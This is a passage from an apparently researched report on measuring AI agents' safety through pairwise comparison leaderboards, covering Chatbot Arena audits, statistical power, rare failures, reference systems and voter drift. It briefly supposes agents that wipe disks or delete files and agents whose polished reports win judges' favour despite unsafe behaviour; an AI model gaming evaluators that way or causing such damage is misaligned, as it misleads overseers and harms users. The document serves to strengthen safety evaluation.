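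An agent's results can vary widely between tasks, at least in games. In the board-game arena of Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Terra, running in the Codex software, outranked an average of 75% of its opponents in three of the ten games, 37% in three others, and 50% over all ten. If only some of the games had been used, it could have looked like one of the best agents or one of the worst, depending on which were chosen.

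On a public site, the tasks also change over time. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that votes from a new source would count. Since March, the site had been turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, which have longer and harder requests and more programming. Arena adjusted for two biases it found in the new votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same developer as the earlier part of the chat. But a model that left the site before March has no votes on these requests, and the adjustments can't show how it would have done on them.

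### Private tests, unequal sampling and retired models

Most of the evidence on how the choice of systems affects a real leaderboard comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which audited Arena using records of about two million votes on chatbot answers. The records cover 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of those models less often than its commercial rivals.

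"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores overstates the winner's quality, even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

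Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about how much a developer can gain this way. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. Arena also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

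The identical copies allow a rough estimate of the gain from luck alone. Their margins of error of about 20 points imply a standard error of about 11. On average, the best of 27 identical entries would score about two standard errors too high, or roughly 20 points. That gain matters near the top of a crowded leaderboard, but it is far less than 100 points.

Collecting new votes on the chosen version removes the effect of luck on its rating. But if the versions differ, the developer has still kept the one voters like best, and new voters will probably like it too. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. It could be harmful for a safety rating, because a developer who tries 27 versions of an agent and releases the judges' favourite may have picked the safest version, or the one whose reports sound most reassuring.

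Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some models far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from Reka, a small company, appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Most of the dispute over open models' share of the votes is about definitions. Arena objected to the paper's figure of about 9%, which covers only fully open-source models. Adding models with public weights brings the paper's figure to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%.

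Appearing often also gives a developer more of the visitors' requests to train on. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate against a fixed rival on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. The result still shows that a model can improve on one site's typical requests without improving elsewhere.

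Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, including 80% of proprietary models and 88 to 89% of open ones, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues simulated four invented models on two kinds of task. When they retired one model halfway through, just as the mix of tasks changed, the whole ranking changed. They chose win rates that differ sharply between the tasks, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first kind and only 20% on the second. The simulation therefore shows that retirement can change a ranking, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. They also warn that removing many models could break the chains of wins between models that the Bradley-Terry method needs to produce finite ratings.

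*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) tests this on 57,477 Arena votes on 64 chatbots. Deleting every vote involving the most influential model removed 6.2% of the votes and changed the rank of 28 other models, one of them by 10 places. But Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, fell by only 0.03, which means that about 30 of the 1,953 remaining pairs changed order. Most of the 28 models therefore swapped places with models ranked close to them. On MT-Bench, a smaller set of comparisons, removing the most influential model deleted 30% of the data and changed no ranks. The best predictor of a model's influence was how well connected it was to the others through comparisons.

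Arena has adopted some of the changes that Singh and colleagues recommended. Since September 2025, it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its release. By April 2026, Arena had promised in its policy to publish a list of retired models and to sample models roughly equally, with extra appearances for new and leading models. But developers can still test several versions privately and withdraw them, so the public can't see how many versions lost.

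### Making ratings comparable

The simplest protection is to have every agent attempt the same tasks and to compare every pair of agents equally often on each task. With 10 agents and 100 tasks, this takes at least 4,500 comparisons. If that is too many, the evaluator can assign pairs to tasks at random, so that no agent is systematically compared with others on the tasks they do worst.

Zhang and colleagues balanced their arena similarly. Each of 12 agents played 12 matches in every game, spread evenly over the seats. They also compared three simple game-playing programs with the agents. Each program played its own 60 matches, with the same games, random seeds, opponents and seats for all three, so the three sets of matches differed only in the program.

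Each round of comparisons has its own zero, so ratings from different rounds aren't comparable, even if each round is balanced. Including the same unchanged reference systems in both rounds can link them. If agent A leads the reference by 150 points in the spring and agent B leads it by 90 in the autumn, A is an estimated 60 points ahead of B, even though the two were never compared directly. This estimate is less certain than either lead: if each lead has a standard error of 20 points, the estimate has a standard error of about 28.

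*RSI Arena* linked its two rounds through a single model, which leaves no way to check the link. With three reference models, an evaluator can check whether their ratings changed by the same amount. Suppose two of them are rated 200 points lower in the autumn and the third is 280 points lower. A change in the scale's zero point would shift all three equally, so the extra 80 points must come from something else, such as noise, different tasks or judges, or a change in the third model. The reference models should also cover a range of behaviour, because comparisons with a model that nearly always loses provide little information about the gaps between the agents that beat it. The evaluator needs stored copies of the reference models, since a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only online.

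Reference systems set the zero point of the scale, but they don't correct a rating model that fits the data poorly. An evaluator can check for a poor fit by refitting the ratings with each system left out in turn, which requires no new runs or verdicts. Removing a system also removes votes, so some change in the ratings is normal, and the evaluator should compare it with the change from deleting the same number of votes at random. If the pool includes clones, the evaluator should leave out the whole family at once. In the circle with four copies of C, removing one copy only reduces B's lead over A from 143 points to 113, but removing all four puts B 147 points behind A.

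Others can repeat these checks only if the evaluator lists every system entered, including private, withdrawn and retired ones, and reports the number of comparisons and the win rate for each pair on each kind of task.

### When a developer chooses the rivals

Suppose the company that makes B publishes a safety leaderboard that ranks B first, above A and four agents built on the same model as C. All the agents are real, every verdict is honest, and every pair has met equally often on the same tasks. B leads A by 143 points, even though judges preferred A in 70% of the direct comparisons between the two. A customer choosing between A and B would learn more from that 70% result, which the ratings don't show, than from B's lead.

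Readers could spot this immediately from the published win rates, or by refitting the model without C's family. But the company could also leave A out. B would then lead the four copies of C by 147 points, the model would fit perfectly, and no refit could show that a rival was missing. The company could also test 27 versions of B and enter only the winner. To prevent both, someone other than the developer has to set the rule for choosing rivals before the first comparison and register every version of B before it runs. The rule could be, for example, to include the ten most widely used agents for that kind of work.

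## How many tasks does a safety rating need?

Some verdicts are due to chance, even when the judges are unbiased and someone independent has chosen the rivals. More comparisons reduce this error but don't correct for biased votes. The number needed depends mainly on how much the agents differ and how often the tasks reveal the difference.

### Margins of error and statistical power

Suppose Alder and Birch meet n times, the judges never call a tie, and Birch's true chance of winning is p. The standard error of Birch's estimated lead, in log-odds, is

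1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

When p is near one half, this is 2/√n. Multiplying by 173.7 converts it to Elo points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin of error for a 95% interval. Kovuru and Jannu combine the steps into one rule:

margin of error ≈ 681 / √n Elo points

The margin is about 68 points either way with 100 decisive verdicts and about 22 with 1,000. If 65% of 100 verdicts are ties, as they were when people in HUMAINE judged trust, ethics and safety, only 35 decisive verdicts remain and the margin grows to 115 points. Counting the ties as half-wins shrinks the margin to about 40 points but shrinks the estimated lead in the same proportion, so this doesn't help.

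Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when the agents are equal. The number of decisive verdicts this takes is approximately

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%.

| True win rate | Lead in Elo points | Decisive verdicts needed | Comparisons needed if 65% are ties |
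|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | about 780 | about 2,240 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 | about 550 |
| 64% | 100 | 98 | 280 |

An evaluation that is too small usually misses a real lead, and exaggerates it when it does find one. An agent has to win at least 61 of 100 decisive verdicts to pass the 5% test, which corresponds to a lead of at least 78 points. If its true lead is 35 points, it will pass about 13% of the time, and the published lead will then be more than twice the real one.

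### Why more votes cannot replace more tasks

Collecting ten votes on each task is cheaper than writing ten times as many tasks. But votes on the same two trajectories tend to agree, so each extra vote adds less information than a vote on a new task would. If the correlation between votes on the same task is 0.5, the earlier formula for judges with correlated errors makes ten votes equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent votes. At that rate, 1,000 votes on 100 tasks are equivalent to about 182 independent votes, and the margin of error is about 50 points instead of the 22 it would be if all 1,000 were independent. Collecting 100 votes on each task would raise the 182 only to 198, and no number of votes on those 100 tasks could raise it above 200.

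The correlation isn't a fault in the judges. If they agreed perfectly, a second vote on the same task would add no information. Extra votes correct individual judges' mistakes, but they can't show how the agents would behave on tasks they haven't attempted.

Collecting more than one vote per task can still be worth the money. If adding a task, including both agents' runs, costs as much as c votes, the most efficient number of votes per task is √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ is the correlation between votes on the same task. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 and a task costs as much as nine votes, the most efficient number is three votes per task.

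All this assumes that the evaluator wants to know about more than the tasks tested. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes measuring performance on a fixed set of questions from estimating performance on the wider range of questions that the set represents. The estimate for the wider range needs a wider interval, because a different selection of questions would have given a different result. In data on 22 language models, some pairs differed significantly on the fixed questions but not in the estimate for the wider range. An office deciding whether to use Birch needs that estimate, since its own tasks won't be the ones in the test.

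### Running the same agent again

An agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this with 60,000 trajectories on 500 programming tasks. They tested three models, each in two software set-ups and at two randomness settings, and ran every combination ten times. A combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' randomness to zero did not remove the variation.

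One of the agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run. It solved 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. These figures measure task success, but repeated attempts matter even more when evaluating safety, because one bad run can do permanent damage. An agent that behaves safely on 97% of its attempts at every task will get through ten attempts without a safety failure on only 74% of the tasks.

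Small differences between agents take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), another study of coding agents, cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs of all 500 tasks (4,500 trajectories per agent), and detecting 1 point takes about 36 runs (18,000 trajectories). *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar need for repeated runs when comparing methods that improve agents automatically. The median gap reported in nine papers was 3.4 points, and detecting it would take 5 to 23 independent runs per method, depending on the benchmark.

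Repeated runs reduce the error from an agent's own inconsistency, but only new tasks reduce the error from the choice of tasks. NIST recommends a statistical model that estimates the two separately. This is useful because average scores don't reveal which error is larger. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, but on one set their results varied more between questions, and on the other they varied more between attempts at the same question. An evaluator who finds more variation between questions should write more tasks, while one who finds more variation between attempts can gain more from further runs.

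### Calculating intervals by task

An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation beforehand can bootstrap by task. They draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keep all the runs and votes for each task together. They then refit the ratings, repeat the process at least a thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), from the job-search company's engineering blog, describes five versions of this method for language models, all of which resample whole inputs.

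Cluster-robust intervals do the same job with a formula. Suppose ten judges vote on each of 100 tasks and always agree, so that Birch wins 50 tasks by ten votes to none and loses the other 50 by the same score. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gives Birch's win rate a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The cluster-robust method first adds up each task's deviations from the average, which come to +5 or −5, and then combines the totals:

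√(100 × 5²) / 1,000 = 0.05

The standard error is 5 percentage points, the same as for 100 independent votes.

Kovuru and Jannu's grouping by judge suits their arena, where each task is submitted once and usually gets one vote. When the same few judges vote on every task in a fixed set, the evaluator has to account for grouping by task as well as by judge.

These methods need a reasonable number of tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested common intervals on simulated data with known true values. The usual interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, should contain the true value 95% of the time. It did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, as were cluster-robust intervals on small sets of grouped questions. On those sets,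 only a Bayesian model of the groups came close to 95%.

For a simple proportion, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual interval when there are few data. The Wilson interval also works for the win rate between two agents. If Birch wins 8 of 10 decisive verdicts, the Wilson interval for its win rate runs from 49% to 94%, or from 7 Elo points behind Alder to nearly 490 ahead. If Birch wins all ten, the usual interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval puts Birch's lead at 166 points or more, with no upper limit.

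Official guidance on agents is more limited. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agents from its best-practice document on automated evaluations. It notes that many of the practices still apply to them, but that they raise further questions about reliability and about the software and test environments around them.

### When failures are rare

The calculations so far assume that most comparisons reveal something about safety. Suppose instead that agent A fails on 1% of tasks and agent B on 3%, independently, and that a judge always notices a failure and otherwise calls a tie. The chance that exactly one of them fails on a task is

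0.01 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0394

so about four tasks in 100 separate the two agents. The usual check is a sign test, which asks how often equally safe agents would split the decisive verdicts at least this unevenly. Five verdicts all in one direction would happen by chance 6.25% of the time, counting both directions, and six would happen 3.1% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs at least six, all in A's favour, and expects only four, of which one will probably favour B. An evaluation of 100 tasks would detect the difference less than 5% of the time, although B fails three times as often.

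Reaching 80% power takes about 30 decisive verdicts, or about 760 tasks. Marking each trajectory safe or unsafe and comparing the failure rates takes about as many tasks, so pairwise judging has no advantage here. If the agents tend to fail on the same tasks, fewer tasks produce a decisive verdict, but a larger share of those verdicts favors A. In the extreme case, where B fails on every task that A fails and on another 2% of tasks, about 400 tasks are enough.

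The option to call a tie matters a great deal in this example. If the judge has to pick a winner and chooses at random when both agents behaved safely, A wins 51% of the comparisons, a lead of 7 Elo points that would take almost 20,000 tasks to detect. Instead of choosing at random, real judges would probably vote for the better-written report or the faster run, and the rating would mostly measure writing quality or speed.

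A company might prefer simply to check that an agent never fails, but a perfect record on a small test is weak evidence too. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 tasks without a failure. The highest failure rate f still consistent with a clean record, at the 95% level, satisfies

(1 − f)^100 = 0.05

which gives about 3%. For n tasks the limit is roughly 3/n, so bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks with no failures. If two agents both have clean records on 100 tasks, each probably fails less than 3% of the time, but their safety verdicts are all ties and don't show which agent fails less often.

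Most agent-safety tests are too small to separate agents like A and B. ToolEmu, which simulates tools with a language model, has 144 cases, and SafePro has 275. AgentHarm has 440 harmful tasks, made from four variations on each of 110 base tasks. AgentDojo, which tests how agents handle planted instructions, began with 629 security cases, made by combining 97 user tasks with 27 planted instructions. Agent-SafetyBench is larger, with 2,000 cases. When a test is built from variations, the number of independent tasks may be much closer to the number of base tasks than to the total.

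Harder tasks can reduce the number needed. If tasks designed to provoke failures raise A's rate to 10% and B's to 30%, 60 to 70 tasks are enough. The result then describes behaviour under pressure, and the agents could rank differently in ordinary use.

Lin and colleagues suggest searching for rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur. Their system, BOA, explores the model's possible continuations at each step, ignoring those below a chosen likelihood. It then estimates the probability that the agent stays safe. On 72 selected prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, BOA found unsafe trajectories that ordinary runs had missed. Each search could run for up to ten minutes on powerful hardware. BOA also needs the model's probabilities for each possible continuation, which outside evaluators often can't access.

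### Rankings that a few votes can overturn

A large number of votes doesn't guarantee a stable first place. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the ratings to confirm the change. Removing just two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

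Oyarhoseini and colleagues later extended the method to reversed or added votes. The table shows how many changes it took to replace the leader in each study.

| Dataset | Votes | Removed (Huang) | Removed (Oyarhoseini) | Reversed (Oyarhoseini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
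| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Both searches are approximate, so although the reported number of changes was enough in each case, a smaller set may exist. That may explain part of the large disagreement on WebDev Arena, where people compare websites built by language models. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-Bench's stability to its expert judges and carefully written questions. But MT-Bench compared only six models, and a leader with a bigger margin is harder to displace regardless of who the judges are.

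These are worst cases, since an accidental loss of votes is very unlikely to remove exactly the two most influential ones. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues made 30 random changes to the Chatbot Arena votes, the ranking hardly moved. Even 30 reversals chosen to do the most damage left Kendall's tau at about 0.985. The two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, so the mistake was to declare either one the winner. Taking margins of error into account reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues counted a swap only if the two models' intervals no longer overlapped afterwards, producing one took about 13 times as many changes on average.

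The two decisive Chatbot Arena votes were losses by a leading model to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote changes a rating more when the result is further from the prediction. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about the two votes, it described them as untypical of what users would prefer. In a safety evaluation, an upset like this could be a voter's mistake, or it could be the one time a usually careful agent wiped a disk. The removal test is useful for finding trajectories that someone should read before publishing the ranking, but it doesn't justify deleting them.

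### Comparing many agents at once

Ten agents form 45 pairs. If all ten are equally safe and an evaluator tests every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs will appear to differ by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by 45. Detecting a 60% win rate with 80% power then takes about 420 decisive verdicts per pair instead of 194.

A Bradley-Terry fit can reduce this number, because each agent's results against the other eight also provide evidence about the gap between any two. With ten agents of similar strength and equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the fit estimates each gap as precisely as five times as many direct comparisons would. About 84 decisive verdicts per pair are then enough, or 3,780 in total. This reduction depends on the model fitting the verdicts, so it disappears when preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C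 to A.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model. Its intervals are designed to be correct for all the systems at once, while ordinary 95% intervals can each be wrong 5% of the time. The method can also use an AI judge's predictions, with a small number of human verdicts to correct for the judge's errors.

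Readers usually want to know an agent's rank, which needs its own interval. Kovuru and Jannu calculate one by drawing a random rating for each agent from its range of plausible ratings, ranking the agents by those draws, and repeating this 2,000 times. The results for their invented example of five agents and 211 votes follow.

| Agent | Rating (95% interval) | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,140 (1,073 to 1,206) | 1 to 2 |
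| B | 1,050 (988 to 1,111) | 1 to 3 |
| C | 992 (931 to 1,053) | 2 to 4 |
| D | 941 (877 to 1,005) | 3 to 5 |
| E | 877 (809 to 945) | 4 to 5 |

More than 80 votes per agent are enough to tell the best agent from the worst, but not to make any agent's rank certain. A came first in 97.3% of the draws. That figure is slightly too high, because the method draws each agent's rating separately. This makes the ranges too narrow, although Kovuru and Jannu believe it makes them wider than necessary. The ratings are measured from the group's average, so an overestimate for one agent tends to go with underestimates for the others. Allowing for this, the chance that A is really ahead of B is about 96%, and A's lead of 90 points has a margin of error of 99. The error from drawing ratings separately shrinks as more agents join.

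### Choosing which pairs to compare

Comparisons between evenly matched agents are the most informative. Each verdict contributes p × (1 − p) to the precision of a rating gap, where p is the probability that one side wins. That is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time, so it takes 278 of these one-sided comparisons to provide as much information as 100 even ones. This is why Kovuru and Jannu's software favours pairs whose result is hard to predict.

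Evaluators can often leave out many comparisons without changing the ranking. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Bradley-Terry ratings to rank 21 AI judges by how well they spotted flaws planted in conversations, and the ranking stayed stable with only some of the results. But the ratings covered nearly 1,200 Elo points, so adjacent judges were about 60 points apart on average. Leaving out comparisons would probably change the ranking more if the agents were closely matched.

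Oyarhoseini and colleagues tried choosing pairs by estimating which new comparisons would most narrow one model's interval. Across seven datasets, 12 comparisons chosen this way narrowed it by between 0.17% and 0.72%, while 12 random ones narrowed it by at most 0.08%. Random selection was a weak baseline because, on a list of 64 models, most random pairs don't include the model in question. Arena's existing method, which also concentrates on that model, did nearly as well as theirs.

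Choosing which pairs to compare saves money, but uneven numbers of comparisons can bias the ratings when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit. Frauen and colleagues calculate which verdicts to buy for the narrowest intervals on a fixed budget, but their method requires every pair to have some chance of being selected on every kind of task.

Safety evaluations should keep tasks that nearly always end in a tie, even though the same reasoning could lead an evaluator to drop them. Agents that rarely fail will tie on almost every task, including the ones where they occasionally do serious damage.

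Deciding when to stop can also bias the result. A public leaderboard updates constantly, and its owner may announce a winner as soon as the lead becomes significant. If two agents are equally safe and an evaluator runs the 5% test after every 100 verdicts, up to 1,000, the chance of declaring a false winner is about 19%. To avoid this, the evaluator can fix the number of tasks in advance or use a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence at each check.

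## Can a relative rating show that a system is safe enough?

An agent is safe enough if it meets a stated standard, such as deleting a wrong file on fewer than 1 task in 1,000. A rating alone can't show that it does, because adding the same constant to every rating fits the pairwise verdicts equally well. The gap between two ratings can't show it either, because very different failure rates can produce the same gap.

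Suppose a judge never misses unsafe behaviour. If exactly one of two agents fails on a task, the judge prefers the other one, and in all other cases the judge calls a tie. Let f_A and f_B be the agents' failure rates. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, A's average score is

1/2 + (f_B − f_A)/2

Tasks on which both agents fail add equally to both failure rates, so the relative rating depends only on the difference between them. Failure rates of 20% for A and 40% for B give A a score of 60%, which is a lead of 70 Elo points. Rates of 0.1% and 20.1%, or 70% and 90%, give the same lead.

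If the evaluator drops the ties and the agents fail independently, the odds that A wins a decisive verdict are

[f_B / (1 − f_B)] / [f_A / (1 − f_A)]

which is B's odds of failing divided by A's.

| A's failure rate | B's failure rate | A's lead, ties as half-wins | A's lead, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 70 | 170 |
| 0.1% | 20.1% | 70 | 960 |
| 70% | 90% | 70 | 235 |
| 1% | 2.62% | 6 | 170 |

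With ties dropped, an agent that fails on one task in five can have the same lead as an agent that fails on one in a hundred. In the third row, A has a clear lead under either method but fails on most tasks.

### Adding a reference system

An evaluator can give the ratings an absolute meaning by including a reference system whose failure rate is known from some other source. For example, someone could spend as long as it takes in the backups to check every trajectory of the reference, and find that it did harm on 10% of the tasks. With ties dropped, a system that leads the reference by D points has a failure rate f that satisfies

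f / (1 − f) = [f_R / (1 − f_R)] × 10^(−D/400)

where f_R is the reference's failure rate. A rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. A lead of 100 points multiplies these odds by 0.562, which gives 0.0625, or a failure rate of about 5.9%. The same lead over a reference that fails 1% of the time implies a rate of 0.6%, and over one that fails 40% of the time, 27%.

This still requires slow checking against ground truth, but only for one system, and the evaluator can use quick comparisons for all the others. But the estimate is rough. With 100 decisive verdicts, a lead of 100 points has a margin of error of about 71 points, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 4.0% to 8.6%, even if the reference's 10% is exact. At these failure rates, collecting 100 decisive verdicts takes about 680 tasks.

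### How the estimate can go wrong

The calculation assumes that the judge is accurate, that failures are independent and equally severe, and that the reference rate holds for the same tasks. Each of these assumptions can easily be false.

Suppose the new system fails on 10% of tasks, as often as the reference, but writes better reports. When both systems behave safely, the judge should call a tie, but one time in ten picks the better report. The new system then wins 17.1% of all comparisons and the reference wins 9%. This gives the new system a lead of about 110 points, which the formula converts to a failure rate of 5.5%.

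An evaluator can look for such errors by planting failures and checking whether the judge finds them. Tang and colleagues did this with conversations, giving a judge credit only if it picked the better conversation, located the flawed turn and named the type of flaw. This rule excludes most lucky guesses. Weaker judges tended to name the same type of flaw repeatedly, so a judge's overall accuracy may hide kinds of failure it rarely recognises.

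Systems often fail on the same hard tasks, which breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, both systems fail on 4, only the reference fails on 6, and only the new system fails on 1. The new system's failure rate is 5%, but its 6 to 1 record in decisive verdicts implies 1.8%. Keeping the ties avoids this error. If n is the number of comparisons, including ties, then

f = f_R − (wins − losses) / n

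which gives 10% − (6 − 1)/100 = 5%, the right answer. But this formula is more sensitive to a biased judge. In the example with the better reports, it gives a failure rate of 1.9% when the true rate is 10%.

If a reference system fails on 10% of tasks, a system that never fails would beat it on those tasks and tie on the rest. With ties counted as half-wins, that is a lead of only about 35 Elo points. If a system leads the reference by much more than that, the judges are probably rewarding something other than safety.

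The reference's failure rate may also have been measured on easier tasks than those in the comparison. If the reference fails on 10% of the audited tasks but 30% of the comparison tasks, a system rated 100 points above it fails on 19% of the comparison tasks, rather than the 5.9% calculated from the audited rate.

The two systems' failures may differ in severity. When the reference fails, it might put files in the wrong folder, while the new system erases disks. If each of the new system's failures does ten times as much damage, a new system that fails on 5.9% of tasks does almost six times as much harm as a reference that fails on 10%. A judge who sees both systems fail may prefer the milder failure, but then the verdicts no longer follow the formula.

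### What "both are bad" votes add

A vote that both sides are bad is an absolute judgement, because it means neither met the voter's standard. Rating methods usually lose this information. *RSI Arena* counts such a vote as half a win for each side, while Moondra and colleagues leave it out and count only ordinary ties as half-wins.

Suppose that in 100 comparisons, voters prefer agent A 45 times and agent B 15 times, and call both bad 40 times. Counting each "both are bad" vote as half a win for each agent gives A a lead of about 108 Elo points, and dropping those votes gives about 191. Neither number shows that voters rejected both agents in 40% of the comparisons.

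The vote counts give more information than the rating. If voters choose "both are bad" exactly when neither run is acceptable, A's run was unacceptable in those 40 comparisons and possibly in the 15 it lost. By the voters' standard, A failed between 40% and 55% of the time, and B between 40% and 85%. These limits depend on the opponent. Against an agent that never fails, A would get no "both are bad" votes however often it failed, so its lower limit would be 0%.

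### Voters who became harder to please

Another weakness of acceptability votes is that voters' standards can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes that Chatbot Arena visitors cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They included only comparisons between models that did not change during that time, because either the developer had fixed the version or the weights were public.

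The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of unchanged models averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The ranking was much steadier. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Given the margin of error, that share could have changed by at most 1.9 points in either direction over more than seven months, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in the first months of the data, although the site had few voters and few models then. The evidence for steady relative verdicts therefore comes only from 2024.

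Most of the change seems to be in the voters. Individual voters became harsher over time, even when judging the same pair of models again, and people who cast their first vote later were harsher from the start. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the requests hardly changed the trend. But the records don't contain the requests themselves, so people may have asked harder questions in ways those controls miss. It is also unclear from the records whether voters demanded more or read more carefully.

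Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using other unchanged models as a reference. For each of 18 models, they used only the pairs without that model to estimate how much harsher voters became each month, then subtracted this from the model's own results. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. For example, suppose voters reject both runs in 12% of an agent's comparisons in the spring and 17% in the autumn. If the share for unchanged pairs rose by 6 points over the same period, the corrected autumn share is 11%, so the agent has probably not become worse.

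The correction removes everything the pairs have in common, which may include real learning by the judges. If judges in the autumn have learned to notice leaked passwords, their harsher verdicts are more accurate, and subtracting the change would remove that improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting both the current share and the corrected one.

These votes were about the quality of chat answers, and raters' standards for safety could instead fall. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average ratings rose sharply without a matching improvement in the work. People who use agents every day may get used to losing files.

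The raw share of "both are bad" votes can also hide progress. An average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average model from May 2023, but voters rejected both answers about as often as before (20.6% compared with 19.4%). A safety evaluator tracking acceptability over time should keep some old trajectories and show them to judges again in every round. Chen and colleagues recommend such fixed answers as a stricter anchor than fixed models, because a fixed model is still given new requests. They also recommend asking voters to pick a winner and, separately, to say whether each answer is acceptable.

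### Comparison with something already accepted

Other fields also argue from comparison, and they show what the reference has to be like.

Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials when it would be wrong to leave patients untreated. They compare a new drug with an established one and try to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose an established antibiotic fails to cure 10% of 1,000 patients and a new one fails to cure 12% of another 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in failure rates runs from −0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. If the margin is 5 points, the new drug passes, even though it is probably slightly worse.

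For this to show that the new drug works, earlier trials must have shown that the established one does, and by much more than 5 points. Otherwise, two useless drugs could each pass as non-inferior to the other. The established drug also has to work as well now as it did in those trials, which may not be true if bacteria have become resistant. Sloppy measurement is especially dangerous because it makes the two drugs look alike. Similarly, a judge who misses every failure and always calls a tie would let any agent pass.

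*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out a common method for assessing risk when a European railway makes a significant change. One way to show that a risk is acceptable is to compare the new system with a similar existing one. The existing system must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval, and have similar functions and operating conditions. If the new system differs from the existing one, the company must show that it is at least as safe or add safety measures. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk acceptance principle* defines such rules in terms of specific hazards, so an improvement in the brakes would not offset a higher risk from the doors.

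To meet these conditions, a reference agent would need a record of real use with known consequences, on similar tasks and with similar access to files and accounts. Developers replace their models so often that few agents will have a long record.

*AILuminate (2025)* presents a chatbot safety benchmark that has a reference but no such conditions. MLCommons, the industry consortium that publishes it, tests single answers to single prompts in twelve hazard categories. AI evaluators judge whether each answer violates the safety rules, and the system's violation rate determines its grade.

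| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
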